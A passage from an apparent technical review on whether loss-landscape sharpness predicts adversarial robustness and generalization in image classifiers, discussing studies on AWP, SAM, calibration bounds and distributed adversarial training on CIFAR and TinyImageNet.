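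The sign of the correlation also isn't stable. Each of these settings has only two correlations, one for each number of attack steps, so a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.18 imply that one is between about 0.15 and 0.2 and the other is between about −0.1 and −0.16. Sharper networks therefore had slightly larger gaps with one number of steps and slightly smaller gaps with the other, but the paper doesn't report which.

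Matching one setting at a time still doesn't reproduce the strong positive correlation among Stutz and colleagues' 19 networks. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the test images they used to measure sharpness, and some from their choice of methods. Their networks range from 3% to 48% robust training error, and those that fit the training data most closely are nearly always the sharpest. A larger collection that varies many settings independently breaks up that pattern.

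### When sharper networks do better

Research on ordinary training has also found cases where sharper networks generalize better. Kim and colleagues cite *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023), which reports that flatter solutions can do worse on data from a different distribution. They also cite it for the point that sharpness may be an unreliable indicator of generalization even when training methods based on sharpness improve performance. Those methods change more than the sharpness of the final weights, so AWP could work even if sharpness doesn't predict which finished networks generalize better.

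*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* makes a stronger case for sharp solutions. The researchers trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet from the same random starting points, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. The regularized networks often reached sharper minima than the unregularized ones, yet they generalized better, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and they were more robust to image corruptions. Even SAM often led to sharper solutions by the paper's sharpness measures.

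According to the paper, sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. A decision boundary that passes close to many examples needs precise weights, so small changes to the weights raise the loss more. In synthetic tasks, tightening the boundary made networks sharper even though they still classified everything correctly. The link between flatness and generalization also depended on the training method. Flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps among those trained without regularization, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM.

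How closely a network fits its training data could also explain some of these results. One of the paper's measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, multiplies the gradient of the loss by the weights. For a simple linear classifier with logistic loss, this product has size 0.27 at a margin of 1 but only 0.003 at a margin of 8. An unregularized network that drives its training loss close to zero can therefore look flat because it is very confident on its training images. Regularization keeps the loss higher, which can make the network look sharper while improving performance on new images.

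Recent work on calibration makes the role of confidence more precise. A network is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* proves that the same quantity limits both calibration error and a standard approximation of the largest Hessian eigenvalue:

$$Q=\mathbb E\big[e^{-m_\epsilon}\big],\qquad \text{calibration error}\le(K-1)\,Q,\qquad \text{sharpness}\le2C^2(K-1)\,Q$$

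Here m_ε is the smallest margin an attacker can produce on an image, K is the number of classes, and C limits how strongly the network's scores respond to changes in its weights. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the margins on those images keep growing. Q then shrinks, and if C stays bounded, both calibration error and sharpness must fall.

Test images are different because some remain misclassified. Each misclassified image has a negative margin, so it contributes more than 1 to the average in Q. For a CIFAR-10 network with 50% robust test error, Q is at least 0.5 and the theorem's upper limit on calibration error is at least 4.5. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't usefully constrain it for such a network on test images. The theorem is more informative about training images, where it shows how a close fit can make a network look flat.

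The paper's experiments illustrate the difference in a small network with two hidden layers, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. With SGD, the correlation between sharpness and calibration error over the course of training was 0.84 on training images and 0.97 on test images. With Muon, an optimizer that evens out the sizes of the gradient's components, it was 0.63 on training images but −0.10 on test images. Muon produced very large margins on training images, so its training calibration error fell almost to zero, but the network remained badly overconfident on test images despite its low sharpness.

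*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares two ways of running adversarial training across several computers. In centralized training, all the computers update one shared set of weights. In decentralized training, each computer keeps its own copy, generates attacks against it and regularly averages its weights with those of its neighbours. The differences between the copies help training leave sharp valleys. Cao and colleagues prove that this favours flatter points when batches are large and attacks are weak.

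Cao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet agreed with the theory when attacks were weak. With stronger attacks, the decentralized networks were sometimes sharper than the centralized ones but were still more accurate on clean images and under AutoAttack. They found that centralized training with large batches had optimized the adversarial loss poorly in these cases. They concluded that flatness matters but doesn't determine robustness alone. They judged flatness from landscape plots, so the comparison doesn't show how much sharper the decentralized networks were.

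In this experiment, the network with the better training fit was both sharper and more robust. In the networks of Stutz and colleagues, a closer fit usually went with greater sharpness and worse robustness. Both results make sense if sharpness increases throughout training, while robustness first improves as the network learns its training images and then declines as it overfits. A study of mostly overfitted networks would then find that flatter ones are more robust, while a study of networks that haven't learned enough would find the opposite.

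This explanation also fits the eight early-stopped RobustBench models, where sharper models tended to have lower adversarial test loss. In the larger study, the correlation between average-case sharpness and robust test accuracy averaged −0.36 across the two groups of networks, those with and without early stopping, with a standard deviation of 0.24. One group must therefore have had a correlation of about −0.5 or −0.6, and the other about −0.1 or −0.2. If the explanation is right, the stronger correlation belongs to the networks without early stopping, but Kim and colleagues don't report the two values separately.

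### The remaining case for flatness

Measurements within a single training run avoid several of these problems, because the architecture, data and training method stay the same. In Stutz and colleagues' plain run, both kinds of sharpness rose along with adversarial test loss once overfitting began. But the network also fitted its training images more closely over the same epochs, so a single run can't separate sharpness from training fit.

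Rising during robust overfitting is an easy test for a sharpness measure to pass. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the worst-case sharpness of the clean loss both did so, but neither was clearly related to robustness across different networks. A measure can therefore be useful for detecting overfitting in a particular run without being a good way to choose between training methods.

The gains from AWP at the best checkpoint are stronger evidence, because preventing late overfitting can't explain them and other regularizers didn't match them. However, Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, while Stutz and colleagues measured only about one point.

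In the reanalysis above, worst-case sharpness, which AWP targets, also kept the stronger relationship with test error. Random weight perturbation made the landscape look just as flat without making networks more robust, so if flatness helps, it is probably flatness in the steepest directions. The evidence is thin, because the AWP network ranked only eighth of the 19 in worst-case sharpness even though it had the fourth-lowest test error. A direct test would compare plain and AWP training at checkpoints with the same robust training error to see whether the AWP network is both flatter in the worst direction and more robust on test images.
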